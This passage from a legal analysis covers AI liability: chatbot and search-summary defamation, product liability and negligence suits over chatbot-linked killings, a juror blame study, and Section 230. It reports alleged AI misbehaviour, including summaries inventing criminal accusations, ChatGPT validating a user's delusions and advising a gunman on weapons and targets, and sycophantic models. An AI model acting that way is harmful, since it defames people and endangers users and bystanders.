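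An AI company can also argue that no human chose the words. Nobody at Google read the sentence about a shooting before a user did, so nobody there could have known that it was false. This argument is persuasive when the company knows only that its system sometimes makes mistakes, which was all that Walters could show. It is weaker after a specific complaint, because people at the company can then know that the system keeps repeating a particular false statement, even though none of them wrote it.

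A California appeals court faced a similar problem in *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952). Someone had written a defamatory remark about a woman on the wall of a bar's toilet, and the bartender left it there after her husband asked him to remove it. The court held that a jury could find the bar's owners liable for republishing the remark, although nobody who worked for them had written it.

An AI company can't remove a false statement from its model the way a bartender can wash one off a wall, because there is no single sentence to erase. It can retrain the model, which may not work, or filter answers about a name, which also hides true information and affects other people with the same name. In 2024 users found that ChatGPT broke off answers that mentioned certain people, which shows that such filters are possible. One of those people was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI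 over a false claim that he had been to prison for bribery.

A complaint letter proves that a company knew about a false statement only if the letter covers that statement. If Starbuck wrote in August about sexual allegations, it is hard to see how Google learned from that letter about a shooting that its tools described in October. The company may also honestly doubt the complaint, since guilty people deny accusations too, and a bare denial rarely proves that a publisher had serious doubts. A good letter therefore quotes the AI's answer, gives the question and date, and includes something the company can check, such as a court record or the fact that none of the cited pages supports the claim.

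Keene's case may be a clearer test of the argument than Starbuck's. In September 2026 Judge Durkin, a federal judge in Illinois, let part of it proceed. Keene amended his complaint in October to allege that AI Overviews kept showing false claims about him until late September 2026, long after he had told Google they were wrong. The claim about a life sentence appears both in the answers he dates to May 2025 and in one from June 2026. If Google received a precise complaint about that claim between those dates, it will be hard to treat the later answer as an unforeseeable glitch.

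### Wolf River Electric and the private plaintiff

Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, noticed in late 2024 that customers were canceling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. The government had never sued it. Wolf River sued Google in a Minnesota court in March 2025.

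The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes one customer who abandoned a $150,000 contract even after Wolf River's chief executive assured them the claims were false. Wolf River estimated its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later put its total damages at between $110 million and $210 million. Google tried to move the case to federal court but missed the thirty-day deadline, so a federal judge sent it back to state court in January 2026. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether the claim is sound.

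According to the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, this claim is considerably stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River does not appear to be a public figure and has evidence of lost business. If it is not a public figure, it would need to prove only negligence. Wolf River also alleges that none of the pages Google cited contained the accusation, so it can offer the kind of evidence that Walters lacked. Its experts could testify that a careful company would have the system compare each summary with its sources and withhold claims that none of them supports. Google could answer with evidence that such checks miss errors or remove accurate answers, and that it already takes reasonable precautions. A jury can weigh that sort of dispute, whereas Walters objected to the product's existence.

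The cancelled contracts also matter because the Supreme Court held in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that private plaintiffs who prove only negligence must show actual injury. The rule applies when the statement concerns a public matter, which would include an attorney general's lawsuit. Wolf River still has to separate customers who left because of the AI summary from those who left for other reasons, and it may struggle to attribute as much as $210 million to a few sentences. Individuals are often worse off, since a job applicant whom an employer quietly rejects after reading a false summary will probably never learn of the summary.

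### Proving who else received the answer

A person written about in a newspaper can buy a copy, and courts presume that somebody read a circulated article. But a chatbot may give one user a false accusation and the next user an accurate answer to the same question. The plaintiff's own screenshots show what the system can generate, but answers that she or her lawyer requested do not normally count as publication. Under *TransUnion*, a federal plaintiff must also show that someone else received the statement to have standing.

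The most useful witness is someone who read the AI's answer and acted on it. Wolf River found such people by asking customers why they had canceled. Someone who suspects that a false summary led an employer, bank or landlord to turn her down can ask what they read and whether they kept a copy.

Some AI answers are public from the start. In *Campact v. xAI*, a German campaign group complained that Grok had falsely described it as receiving government money. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* explains that the group found the claim because the whole exchange was visible on X. AI Overviews fall between a public post and a private chat. Google shows them to people who did not ask for an AI answer, and many people may enter the same search.

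For private chats, the best evidence is in the company's records. In the copyright litigation over ChatGPT, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve all its outputs, and Judge Stein refused in June 2025 to reconsider the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). In January 2026 he upheld an order to hand over 20 million anonymized chat logs, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). A defamation plaintiff needs only the chats that mention her, which a random sample could easily miss, so she should ask for a search of all the records by name. Anonymized results would show how many users received the accusation and in what words, but not who they were or how they interpreted it. She should also ask the company early to keep the relevant logs, because it may otherwise delete them routinely.

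If the logs are gone, repeated testing can support an inference that someone saw the false statement. Suppose that 500 people searched for a man's name last year and that tests produce a false accusation in one answer out of 100. The chance that all 500 received a clean answer is 0.99 to the 500th power, or about 0.7 percent. About five people probably saw the accusation. The estimate is reliable only if the tests use the version of the system that was running at the time and the questions that ordinary users ask. A test that asks the system to "list his crimes" is of little use if users typed only his name.

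### Orders to stop, in Germany and elsewhere

US courts are reluctant to forbid speech before a final ruling that it is false, because the First Amendment disfavors such orders. After that ruling, many will forbid the defendant to repeat the statement. German courts act much sooner, and they have already ordered two AI companies to stop making particular claims.

In the larger case, two related publishing companies complained about AI Overviews that appeared when someone searched for one of their brands together with the German word for "scam", a search that Google's autocomplete suggested. The answers began with "Yes", listed the supposed tricks and advised customers on what to do. The system had confused the publishers with other businesses. They sent Google a formal complaint on February 2, 2026, and submitted it again through the company's online form. On May 28 the regional court in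 Munich, LG München I (2026), issued a preliminary order prohibiting Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court awarded no damages.

The judges treated the Overviews as Google's own statements because the system had worded and arranged the answers itself, and none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious businesses. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a statement is not excused because users can check it, and that the feature would be of little use if they had to check every answer. It added that if the publishers could not sue Google, they would have had no one to sue over the invented parts, since the websites had never made those claims.

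German law did not require the publishers to prove fault for this kind of order, so the court did not need to ask what anyone at Google knew. It did consider whether a duty to check might begin only after a complaint, and found that Google had received one and still had not compared the summary with its sources. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests that this duty could matter more to search companies than the question of authorship. Google told reporters that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that it would appeal (So, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, 2026).

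Other German judges may disagree. Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court declined to treat AI search summaries as the search company's own commercial communication, because users understand that the content comes from other websites. Grünecker finds the Berlin view closer to how AI search works. But that case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, where even an accurate summary can cause a dispute. It is harder to attribute an accusation to other websites when none of them contains it. The Hamburg court that heard Campact's complaint in September 2025 also granted a temporary injunction, against xAI.

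European data protection law protects only living individuals, so the publishers could not use it, but an ordinary person in Munich would have had this further claim.

In Canada, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google after an AI summary falsely identified him as a sex offender. OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026) reports that a concert was canceled as a result. Canadian law has no actual malice rule, even for public figures. MacIsaac has to show that the words were defamatory, referred to him and reached someone else. Google would then have to establish a defense, such as truth.

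## Product liability and negligence claims by people who never used the system

Someone shot by a chatbot's user claims that a company sold something unsafe or acted carelessly and that she got hurt, rather than complaining about a picture or a false statement. Most people who sue AI companies over physical injuries plead both product liability and negligence.

### Defective designs and missing warnings

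In most US states, a company that sells a defective product is strictly liable for the injuries the defect causes, even if the company was careful. The plaintiff must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured her. In AI cases, she usually alleges a failure to warn of a danger or a design defect, meaning a design that makes the product unreasonably dangerous.

California's Supreme Court set out two ways to prove a design defect in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). The plaintiff can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that its design caused her injury, in which case the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The second option helps plaintiffs in AI cases because the company holds the test results. Many other states expect the plaintiff to identify a safer design that the company could reasonably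 have used. For a chatbot, she might propose a filter that ends conversations about planning an attack, or a memory feature that doesn't carry a user's delusions from one chat into the next.

Failure-to-warn claims are harder for non-users to make, because the warning would normally go to the user, and a man who wants to kill someone will not stop because he reads that chatbots can encourage violence. The plaintiff has to name someone who would have acted on the warning, such as a parent who would have taken the app away.

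### Bystanders

In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a nearly new car allegedly lost its drive shaft, crossed the road and hit an oncoming vehicle. The people in the other vehicle had bought nothing from the manufacturer, but California's Supreme Court let them sue in strict liability. It reasoned that bystanders deserve, if anything, more protection than buyers, who can inspect a product or choose a reputable brand. Florida's Supreme Court adopted the same rule in *West v. Caterpillar* (1976), and most other states have too. For a bystander to recover, the danger to bystanders must be reasonably foreseeable.

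A person who has never used ChatGPT can sue under the same rules as a subscriber. She may be in a stronger position, because she never accepted terms of service that limit where and how users can sue.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict liability applies only to products, and courts have generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products. In 1997 a 14-year-old shot and killed three fellow students at a Kentucky school. The victims' parents sued the makers of video games, a film and websites that he had used. The Sixth Circuit ruled against them in *James v. Meow Media* (2002), holding that the ideas in a game are not a product and that the companies could not have foreseen the attack. An AI company can make the same arguments about the words its chatbot generates.

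The main ruling the other way is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play invented characters. She sued the app's maker, its two founders, and Google, where the founders had developed the underlying technology. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the case, taking the allegations as true.

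Conway distinguished the app's design from what the chatbots wrote. Garcia objected to some of the messages, but she also complained that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and made its characters seem human. Conway held that Character.AI was a product insofar as the claims arose from defects like these rather than from the ideas in the conversations. She drew on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a Florida trial court had treated the ride-hailing app as a product. A Lyft driver, allegedly distracted by the app, had hit the plaintiff.

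The companies also argued that the First Amendment protects what the chatbots wrote. Conway replied that they had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She was "not prepared" to call chatbot output speech at that stage, but left open whether it could be. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, as Dupré reported in *Judge Slaps Down Attempt to Throw Out Lawsuit*.

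Two of Conway's other rulings matter when one company builds a model and another offers it to the public. She held that Google could be liable as a component maker because it had allegedly contributed technology and helped integrate its models into the app. She also held that Google could be liable for aiding and abetting because its staff had allegedly studied the dangers, which suggested that it knew the product was defective.

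No appeals court reviewed Conway's opinion. She refused in July 2025 to let the companies appeal early, according to the National Law Review. Scenarica's *The Warning Label* reports that the case then settled together with others in four states. Other judges may follow her opinion but don't have to.

Lawyers nevertheless cite it widely. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, treats it as an extension of earlier social media rulings, in which judges asked whether each of a platform's functions resembled a product. The next important ruling may come from San Francisco, where a judge coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026 as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Users or their families brought many of these cases, but a decision that ChatGPT is a product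 would also help non-users under the bystander rule.

Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports Google's argument, in a California suit over a user's suicide, that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability. The argument has some merit because a chatbot generates each answer anew, whereas a jury can examine a car that is the same for every buyer. But the filters, memory and training are the same for large numbers of users, so a plaintiff who challenges those has a much better chance than one who objects to a particular sentence.

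### Injuries to dignity, reputation or income

Even if an AI system is a product, strict liability mainly covers physical injury and property damage. It fits poorly when the only harm is humiliation, a lost reputation or lost income.

After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles drove residents away, local businesses sued the gas company for lost income. California's Supreme Court held in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) that they could not recover in negligence for purely financial losses. Courts worry that such losses spread without limit, and the same worry applies to an AI error that causes thousands of people to lose a sale or a job.

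Harm to reputation falls under defamation law, which requires fault. If Robert Starbuck could sue Google over its false statements as a design defect, he would not have to prove actual malice. Courts are unlikely to allow that. The Supreme Court held in *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988) that a public figure could not avoid the actual malice rule by suing over a parody for emotional distress instead of defamation. Judge Cason made a related point in Mark Walters's case against OpenAI when she refused to hold the company liable for every error.

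Doe's claim against xAI over the altered photograph is a good test of whether product liability covers injuries to dignity. Most of the design-defect theory fits her case. She can point to safer designs that other companies allegedly use, and Grok itself published the image, so xAI can't blame the publication on a user. But her injuries are distress and five hours' lost pay, and a judge could dismiss her strict liability claim on that ground without deciding whether Grok's design was defective.

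She might do better with negligence. In *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980), a doctor wrongly diagnosed a woman with syphilis and told her to inform her husband. California's Supreme Court let the husband sue for serious emotional distress, though he was not the doctor's patient and had no physical injury. Later decisions have read the case narrowly, usually requiring that the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of its own. Medical evidence helps in both kinds of claim, so the plaintiffs whom Grok allegedly depicted as minors may have stronger claims if doctors have diagnosed lasting trauma. According to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*, a California federal judge has refused to pause the women's case or move it to Texas.

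### California's AB 316

A company might also argue that nobody designed the harmful behaviour, because the AI system produced it on its own. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used the AI system may not argue that it caused the plaintiff's alleged harm autonomously.

The statute does not create a new claim or make the company strictly liable. A defendant can still argue that its design was reasonable, that it could not have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was at fault. In a shooting case, OpenAI could not defend itself by arguing that ChatGPT acted on its own in encouraging the gunman, but it could argue that the gunman was responsible for the shooting. It might also dispute whether the statute covers events before 2026 or cases decided under another state's law.

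### When a user attacks someone else

To win in negligence, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that the failure caused her injury. Duty is hard to establish when the immediate cause was another person's violence, because American courts generally do not require anyone to protect strangers from a third person.

The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the university that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to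 protect that person. The duty arose from the special relationship between therapist and patient.

California's courts and legislature have kept the duty to warn potential victims narrow. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighborhood, and he killed one within a day. The court found no duty to warn because he had not threatened anyone identifiable. A California statute now limits therapists' liability to cases involving a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

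No special relationship is required if the defendant itself created the danger. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers raced to find him, and one of them forced another motorist off the road and killed him. The court upheld a verdict against the station because it had encouraged the reckless driving. People suing AI companies similarly argue that the chatbot added to the danger by encouraging the user. The companies describe themselves as strangers who merely failed to prevent a crime.

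Courts have disagreed about whether software makers owe a duty to people hit by drivers using their apps. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a California appeals court held that Apple owed no duty to a family whose car was hit by a driver using FaceTime, even though Apple had patented a way to lock the app for drivers. In *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022), a driver using a Snapchat feature that displayed her speed had badly injured a man in another car. Georgia's Supreme Court held that the company had a duty to design its product with such foreseeable risks in mind, but left open whether the feature had caused the crash.

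In the AI cases, the user's act is usually a deliberate crime. Courts often treat a crime as a superseding cause, one that breaks the link between the defendant's carelessness and the injury. They make an exception when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A landlord who leaves an apartment building's locks broken can't escape liability by pointing out that a burglar chose to enter. The same reasoning could apply to a company that knew its chatbot was helping people plan violence.

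States differ on how much a company must have foreseen. In Florida, anyone who creates and can control a general, foreseeable risk to others must take care to reduce it. Conway found that Garcia's allegations satisfied that rule, since the companies had allegedly known of the dangers before releasing the app. Under this rule, a plaintiff would not have to show that anyone at the company knew about a particular user.

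### The killing of Suzanne Adams

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in their Connecticut home and then killed himself. He had spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT. That December, First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a San Francisco state court. The bank alleges that the chatbot accepted Soelberg's delusions and expanded them into an elaborate set of conspiracies against him. The complaint draws on conversations he had posted on social media, so OpenAI may hold much more evidence.

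Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT had convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him. Both estates claim design defect and failure to warn, in strict liability and in negligence. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, Soelberg's estate says OpenAI knew that the model he used, GPT-4o, was risky for mentally ill people and rushed its safety checks. The alleged knowledge is about mentally ill users in general, with no suggestion that anyone at OpenAI had read Soelberg's chats.

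OpenAI asked federal judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the son's case because it overlapped with the bank's, and he refused in April 2026. He did not decide whether either estate has a good claim, but his reasons matter to non-users. He wrote that a design that encourages a user to harm himself does not necessarily encourage him to harm others in the way that caused Adams's death. He added that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risk the company knew or should have known about, and that the risk to Adams may not be the same as the risk to her son.

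Adams's executor needs evidence that OpenAI could foresee violence against people around vulnerable users, not only evidence that ChatGPT endangers the users themselves. Adams was clearly identifiable, though, because her son had allegedly discussed her with the chatbot for months, by name or by relationship.

### The Tumbler Ridge school shooting

The Tumbler Ridge families have the strongest allegations about what a defendant knew. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account for gun violence. The families allege that the company's investigators judged her a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but managers overruled them. OpenAI deactivated the account without telling the police. Van Rootselaar opened a second one, which the company says it discovered only after the attack. On February 10, 2026, according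 to the authorities, she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at the school, and then herself.

Seven victims' families sued in April, including the family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who was catastrophically injured in the shooting. Her lawyers plead negligence, product liability, and aiding and abetting. They say the ban on the account did little, since OpenAI's own help page explained how to register again with another email address. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* describes how they address the lack of a special relationship. Many people use ChatGPT as a therapist, as Altman has said, and the lawyers argue that OpenAI was in effect practising psychology without a licence and so took on a therapist's duty to act on a threat.

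A judge may find it too great a stretch to compare OpenAI to a therapist, who has one patient in the room and professional training to assess him. OpenAI also never agreed to treat anyone. But the Tumbler Ridge families do not need that comparison if they show that OpenAI began to protect the public and did it carelessly. American courts sometimes hold people to a duty they have voluntarily taken on, especially if their efforts made matters worse or led others to rely on them. OpenAI has a team that reviews threats and a stated policy of notifying the police about imminent and credible risks. Its lawyers can respond that nobody in Tumbler Ridge knew of the team, so nobody relied on it.

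The families would then have to show that a report would have prevented the shooting. That depends on what the police would have done with an eight-month-old warning, which discovery from OpenAI alone can't settle. The contents of the second account, which are not public, also matter. The design defect claim would be stronger if the account contains months of further planning that OpenAI's systems missed, but if it contains nothing about violence, OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT had little to do with the attack.

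Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected such a claim by the family of a man killed in a terrorist attack, because the social media companies had given the terrorists the same service as everyone else. ChatGPT is also open to everyone, but the families can reply that its answers, unlike Twitter's service, are tailored to each user's situation. They will also stress that OpenAI's staff had read this user's messages.

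The thirty complaints of September 2026 added a different kind of plaintiff, people who were at the school, including students, teachers and the principal, some of whom may not have been shot. Someone who only feared for her life has the same difficulty as Doe in proving a compensable injury, though courts are more willing to compensate distress when a person was in physical danger. The new plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI's public relations executives decided not to call the police. Bond reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied this and called the claim about one executive "absolutely false". Altman had apologized to the town in April for not alerting the police, but his apology does not establish that the law required OpenAI to alert them.

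If the courts recognize a duty to report, they will have to say how strong the warning signs must be before it applies. Suppose that OpenAI flags 100,000 accounts a year for violent talk and that ten of those users go on to attack someone. If it reported every flagged account, 99,990 of the reports would concern people who were never going to hurt anyone, many of them novelists, worried relatives or teenagers showing off. California courts weigh such consequences when they decide whether a duty exists. The families' best answer is that the duty they need would cover only accounts that trained reviewers have already judged to be dangerous.

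### The Florida State University shooting

On April 17, 2025, a gunman at Florida State University killed two people and wounded six. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say that ChatGPT advised the accused, Phoenix Ikner, on weapons and on when and where to find the most victims. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, died in the attack, sued OpenAI in May 2026. Madison Askins, who was injured by a bullet, sued in July, and Reese Gourley, another survivor, sued in August, as Cross (2026) reports in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*.

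OpenAI denies wrongdoing. It says it found an account linked to the gunman soon after the attack and gave the information to the police. Nobody seems to allege that its staff had noticed him before the attack, which is the main difference from Tumbler Ridge. The Florida plaintiffs rely instead on what OpenAI knew about its product.

Askins's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) shows how lawyers build a design-defect claim after *Garcia*. She concentrates on features that OpenAI's engineers can adjust, including the chatbot's sycophancy (its tendency to agree with and flatter its user), its personality, a memory of past conversations that is on by default, and the system that sends alarming chats to human reviewers. She also quotes OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer. Focusing on these features keeps the claim from depending on the content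 of particular answers, which a court might not regard as a product.

Some of her evidence came too late to show what OpenAI knew at the time. She cites an update to GPT-4o that the company withdrew because it had made the model too flattering, but OpenAI released that update about a week after the shooting, so Ikner can't have used it. The admission about long conversations dates from August 2025. Federal rules also prevent a plaintiff from using later safety improvements to prove that a product was defective, though she can use them to show that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes it. These documents do show that OpenAI controls sycophancy in its models.

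Causation may be harder. Askins alleges that Ikner could not have carried out the attack without ChatGPT, which is hard to prove when many people have committed similar crimes without a chatbot. She may not have to prove that much, because where several causes combine, courts often ask only whether the defendant's conduct contributed substantially to the injury. Chat logs from the hours before the shooting could persuade a jury that it did, particularly if ChatGPT encouraged him. If ChatGPT only supplied facts that he could have found with a search engine, its contribution looks smaller.

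OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss Joshi's suit over the Florida State University shooting. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That would be a good defense in California against a claim based only on failure to warn. Under Florida's rule on general risks, however, the plaintiffs can reply that OpenAI created the danger when it released the product. OpenAI also relies on the First Amendment, and Joshi has filed a response.

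The three groups of cases affect one another. Gebala's lawyers cite the Florida shooting and attacks in Las Vegas and Finland as proof that OpenAI knew by June 2025 that people were using ChatGPT to plan violence. Each new attack makes the next one easier to foresee, so later victims may have better claims than Adams's executor or Joshi.

### Who can sue for the dead

A killing can lead to two kinds of claim. A wrongful death claim compensates close relatives for their own losses, such as the dead person's income and companionship. A survival action belongs to the estate, which takes over the claim the person would have had if she had lived. First County Bank, as Adams's executor, brings both. Her estate might recover for her pain and fear before she died, because California had a temporary rule allowing this when the bank sued.

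Each state decides which relatives qualify for a wrongful death claim. California puts the spouse, domestic partner and children first. In Florida, the dead person's representative brings a single case for the estate and the surviving relatives. Friends and unmarried partners usually have no claim.

The law where the victim lived can reduce an award even when the suit is filed in the United States. British Columbia compensates relatives mainly for their financial losses, so parents who lose a child there recover little. This may be one reason the Tumbler Ridge families sued in San Francisco. It also gives OpenAI an incentive to argue that Canadian law should apply.

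Injured survivors sue in their own names, as Askins did, or through a parent if they are children.

### How jurors share out the blame

If one of these cases reaches a jury, the jurors will probably have to assign percentages of fault to the company and its user. Some may want to blame the AI system, which is not a legal person and can't pay. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested where that blame goes when the law doesn't let jurors assign fault to the system.

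Researchers recruited 199 Americans online to act as jurors. Each read two of four stories about accidental harm involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping call made with a cloned voice, a dangerous diet plan, a leaked manuscript and an AI agent's deletion of business data. They first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide it again among the other three.

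In the first round, 36 percent of participants gave the AI system some of the blame in at least one story, and they did so in 97 of the 389 usable answers. The system got blame more often in stories where the deployer helped cause the harm, such as the deleted data story (37 percent of answers), than in the diet story (under 10 percent).

After the researchers removed the AI system, at least some of its share of the blame moved to the victim, the user or both, rather than all going to the deployer, in 71 of the 97 answers (73 percent). That figure depends on the assumption that a deployer should answer for everything its system does. The researchers also used a milder test, which counted only answers where the victim or user ended up with more than a proportional share of the system's blame. That happened in 27 percent of answers.

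In a third round, the researchers showed all the participants how their percentages would translate into money. About two-thirds also learned about a rule, like those in some states, under which a small change in the percentages can decide whether the victim loses her whole award or whether one defendant has to pay all of it. Jurors who knew this might adjust their findings to help her, but few did. Among participants who had learned about the rule, 10 of 258 answers crossed one of these thresholds, compared with 3 of 131 among those who had not. None of the participants who explained their answers mentioned the money.

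The study's results apply less to shootings than to accidents. No user in its stories meant to hurt anyone, and a juror would probably blame a murderer far more than a careless editor. The participants also decided alone, from short written summaries, without hearing lawyers or other jurors. The most relevant result for bystanders is that blame shifted from the AI system to the user more often than to the victim. A jury has little reason to blame a bystander, who had no part in the conversation, but the user may have no money to pay damages.

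### A $1 million award

Suppose a user with no assets injures a stranger after a chatbot encouraged him. The jury sets her damages at $1 million, with $400,000 for medical bills and lost earnings and $600,000 for pain and distress. The jurors think the user is 50 percent to blame, the developer 30 percent and the AI system 20 percent. The judge tells them that the AI system can't be at fault, so they have to reassign its 20 percent.

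The amount the victim can collect then depends on the state. Some states make each defendant pay only its own share. Others apply joint and several liability, which lets her collect the whole award from any one wrongdoer, who must then try to recover the others' shares. California applies joint liability to financial losses and separate shares to pain and distress. The table shows what the victim would get from the developer, given that she gets nothing from the user.

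| Where the jury puts the AI system's 20% | Fault of user / developer / victim | Separate shares | California's mixed rule | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the developer | 50 / 50 / 0 | $500,000 | $700,000 | $1,000,000 |
| On user and developer in proportion | 62.5 / 37.5 / 0 | $375,000 | $625,000 | $1,000,000 |
| On the user | 70 / 30 / 0 | $300,000 | $580,000 | $1,000,000 |
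| On the victim | 50 / 30 / 20 | $300,000 | $500,000 | $800,000 |

When each defendant owes only its own share, the victim loses $200,000 if the jurors assign the AI system's blame to the user instead of the developer. Joint and several liability prevents that loss, because the developer has to cover the user's share, however large. It doesn't help if the jurors put the blame on her, and in the few states that deny compensation to anyone even slightly at fault, she would get nothing. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. Developers would object that a company with 1 percent of the fault could then owe the whole $1 million.

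Florida has mostly abolished joint and several liability for negligence, so a negligent defendant usually pays only its own share of the damages, but violent crimes can be an exception. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), an unknown attacker shot a man in a Walmart parking lot, and the man sued the store and the property's owner over poor security. Florida's Supreme Court held that the jury should not assign any fault to the gunman, because the store and the owner should not be able to shift their liability to the criminal they had failed to guard against. If a court applied that rule to OpenAI, a Florida jury that found it negligent could make it pay the university's victims the full award, even if the jurors blamed the gunman far more.

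## Defences that can end a claim early

Few AI cases will reach a jury that divides up the blame. A company can often end a case sooner, or make it much harder to pursue, with a defense that has little to do with how serious the injury is. AI companies rely mainly on Section 230, the First Amendment and their own terms of service.

### Section 230 and who created the content

In 1995 a New York judge held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because it moderated its message boards. Congress responded the next year with Section 230, which bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided.

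The Ninth Circuit set out a three-part test for the Section 230 defense in *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009). The defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, which includes almost any website or app. The plaintiff's claim must treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker, as a defamation claim does. The information must come from another "information content provider".

For generative AI, the third part matters most. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. One post can therefore have two providers, and a company that helped create it has no immunity for it. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a site helps develop unlawful content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The site lost immunity for questions that made users disclose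 their sex and sexual orientation, but kept it for a blank box in which users wrote whatever they liked.

The second part of the test can help people injured by a user. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of two young men who died in a speeding car sued over the Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect Snap, because the parents were suing it as a product designer, not as a publisher. A shooting victim who objects to a chatbot's memory or sycophancy can make the same argument.

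Section 230 also has no effect on intellectual property law, but appeals courts disagree about whether this exception covers the right of publicity, which is a matter of state law. In 2007, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, limited the exception to federal intellectual property law. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, held that the exception includes the right of publicity and let a newscaster sue over an advertisement that used her photograph. A person whose face a company has used may therefore avoid Section 230 in Pennsylvania but not in California, where many AI companies are based.

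### Meta's scam advertisements

The rulings closest to generative AI concern fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Australian businessman Andrew Forrest sued Meta over advertisements that used his face to promote fake investments. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), Judge Pitts, who now has Jane Doe's case against xAI, declined to dismiss the suit under Section 230. Forrest alleged that Meta's software helped determine what the advertisements looked like, and Pitts thought this might amount to a material contribution but did not decide whether it did.

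*Bouck v. Meta* went further because Meta's tools allegedly wrote some of the fraudulent content. The plaintiffs lost money when scammers talked up a Chinese penny stock and then sold their own shares. They had found the scheme through advertisements that appeared to feature well-known investors, such as Kevin O'Leary of the television show *Shark Tank*. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, a post on Tushnet's blog, describes three tools. One chose the advertisement's format, another recombined the advertiser's own pictures and text, and the third, Advantage+ Creative, used generative AI to produce new text and images. When a Reuters journalist asked Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement about earning 10 percent a week, it added a line of its own about escaping life "paycheck to paycheck".

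In March 2026 Judge Seeborg held that, if the allegations were true, Section 230 did not protect Meta. He wrote that the scammers had supplied the inspiration, but "that language is still the creation of Meta". Meta argued that its tools were neutral, and Seeborg replied that Section 230 protects a service when it arranges what its users provide but does not cover information the service creates.

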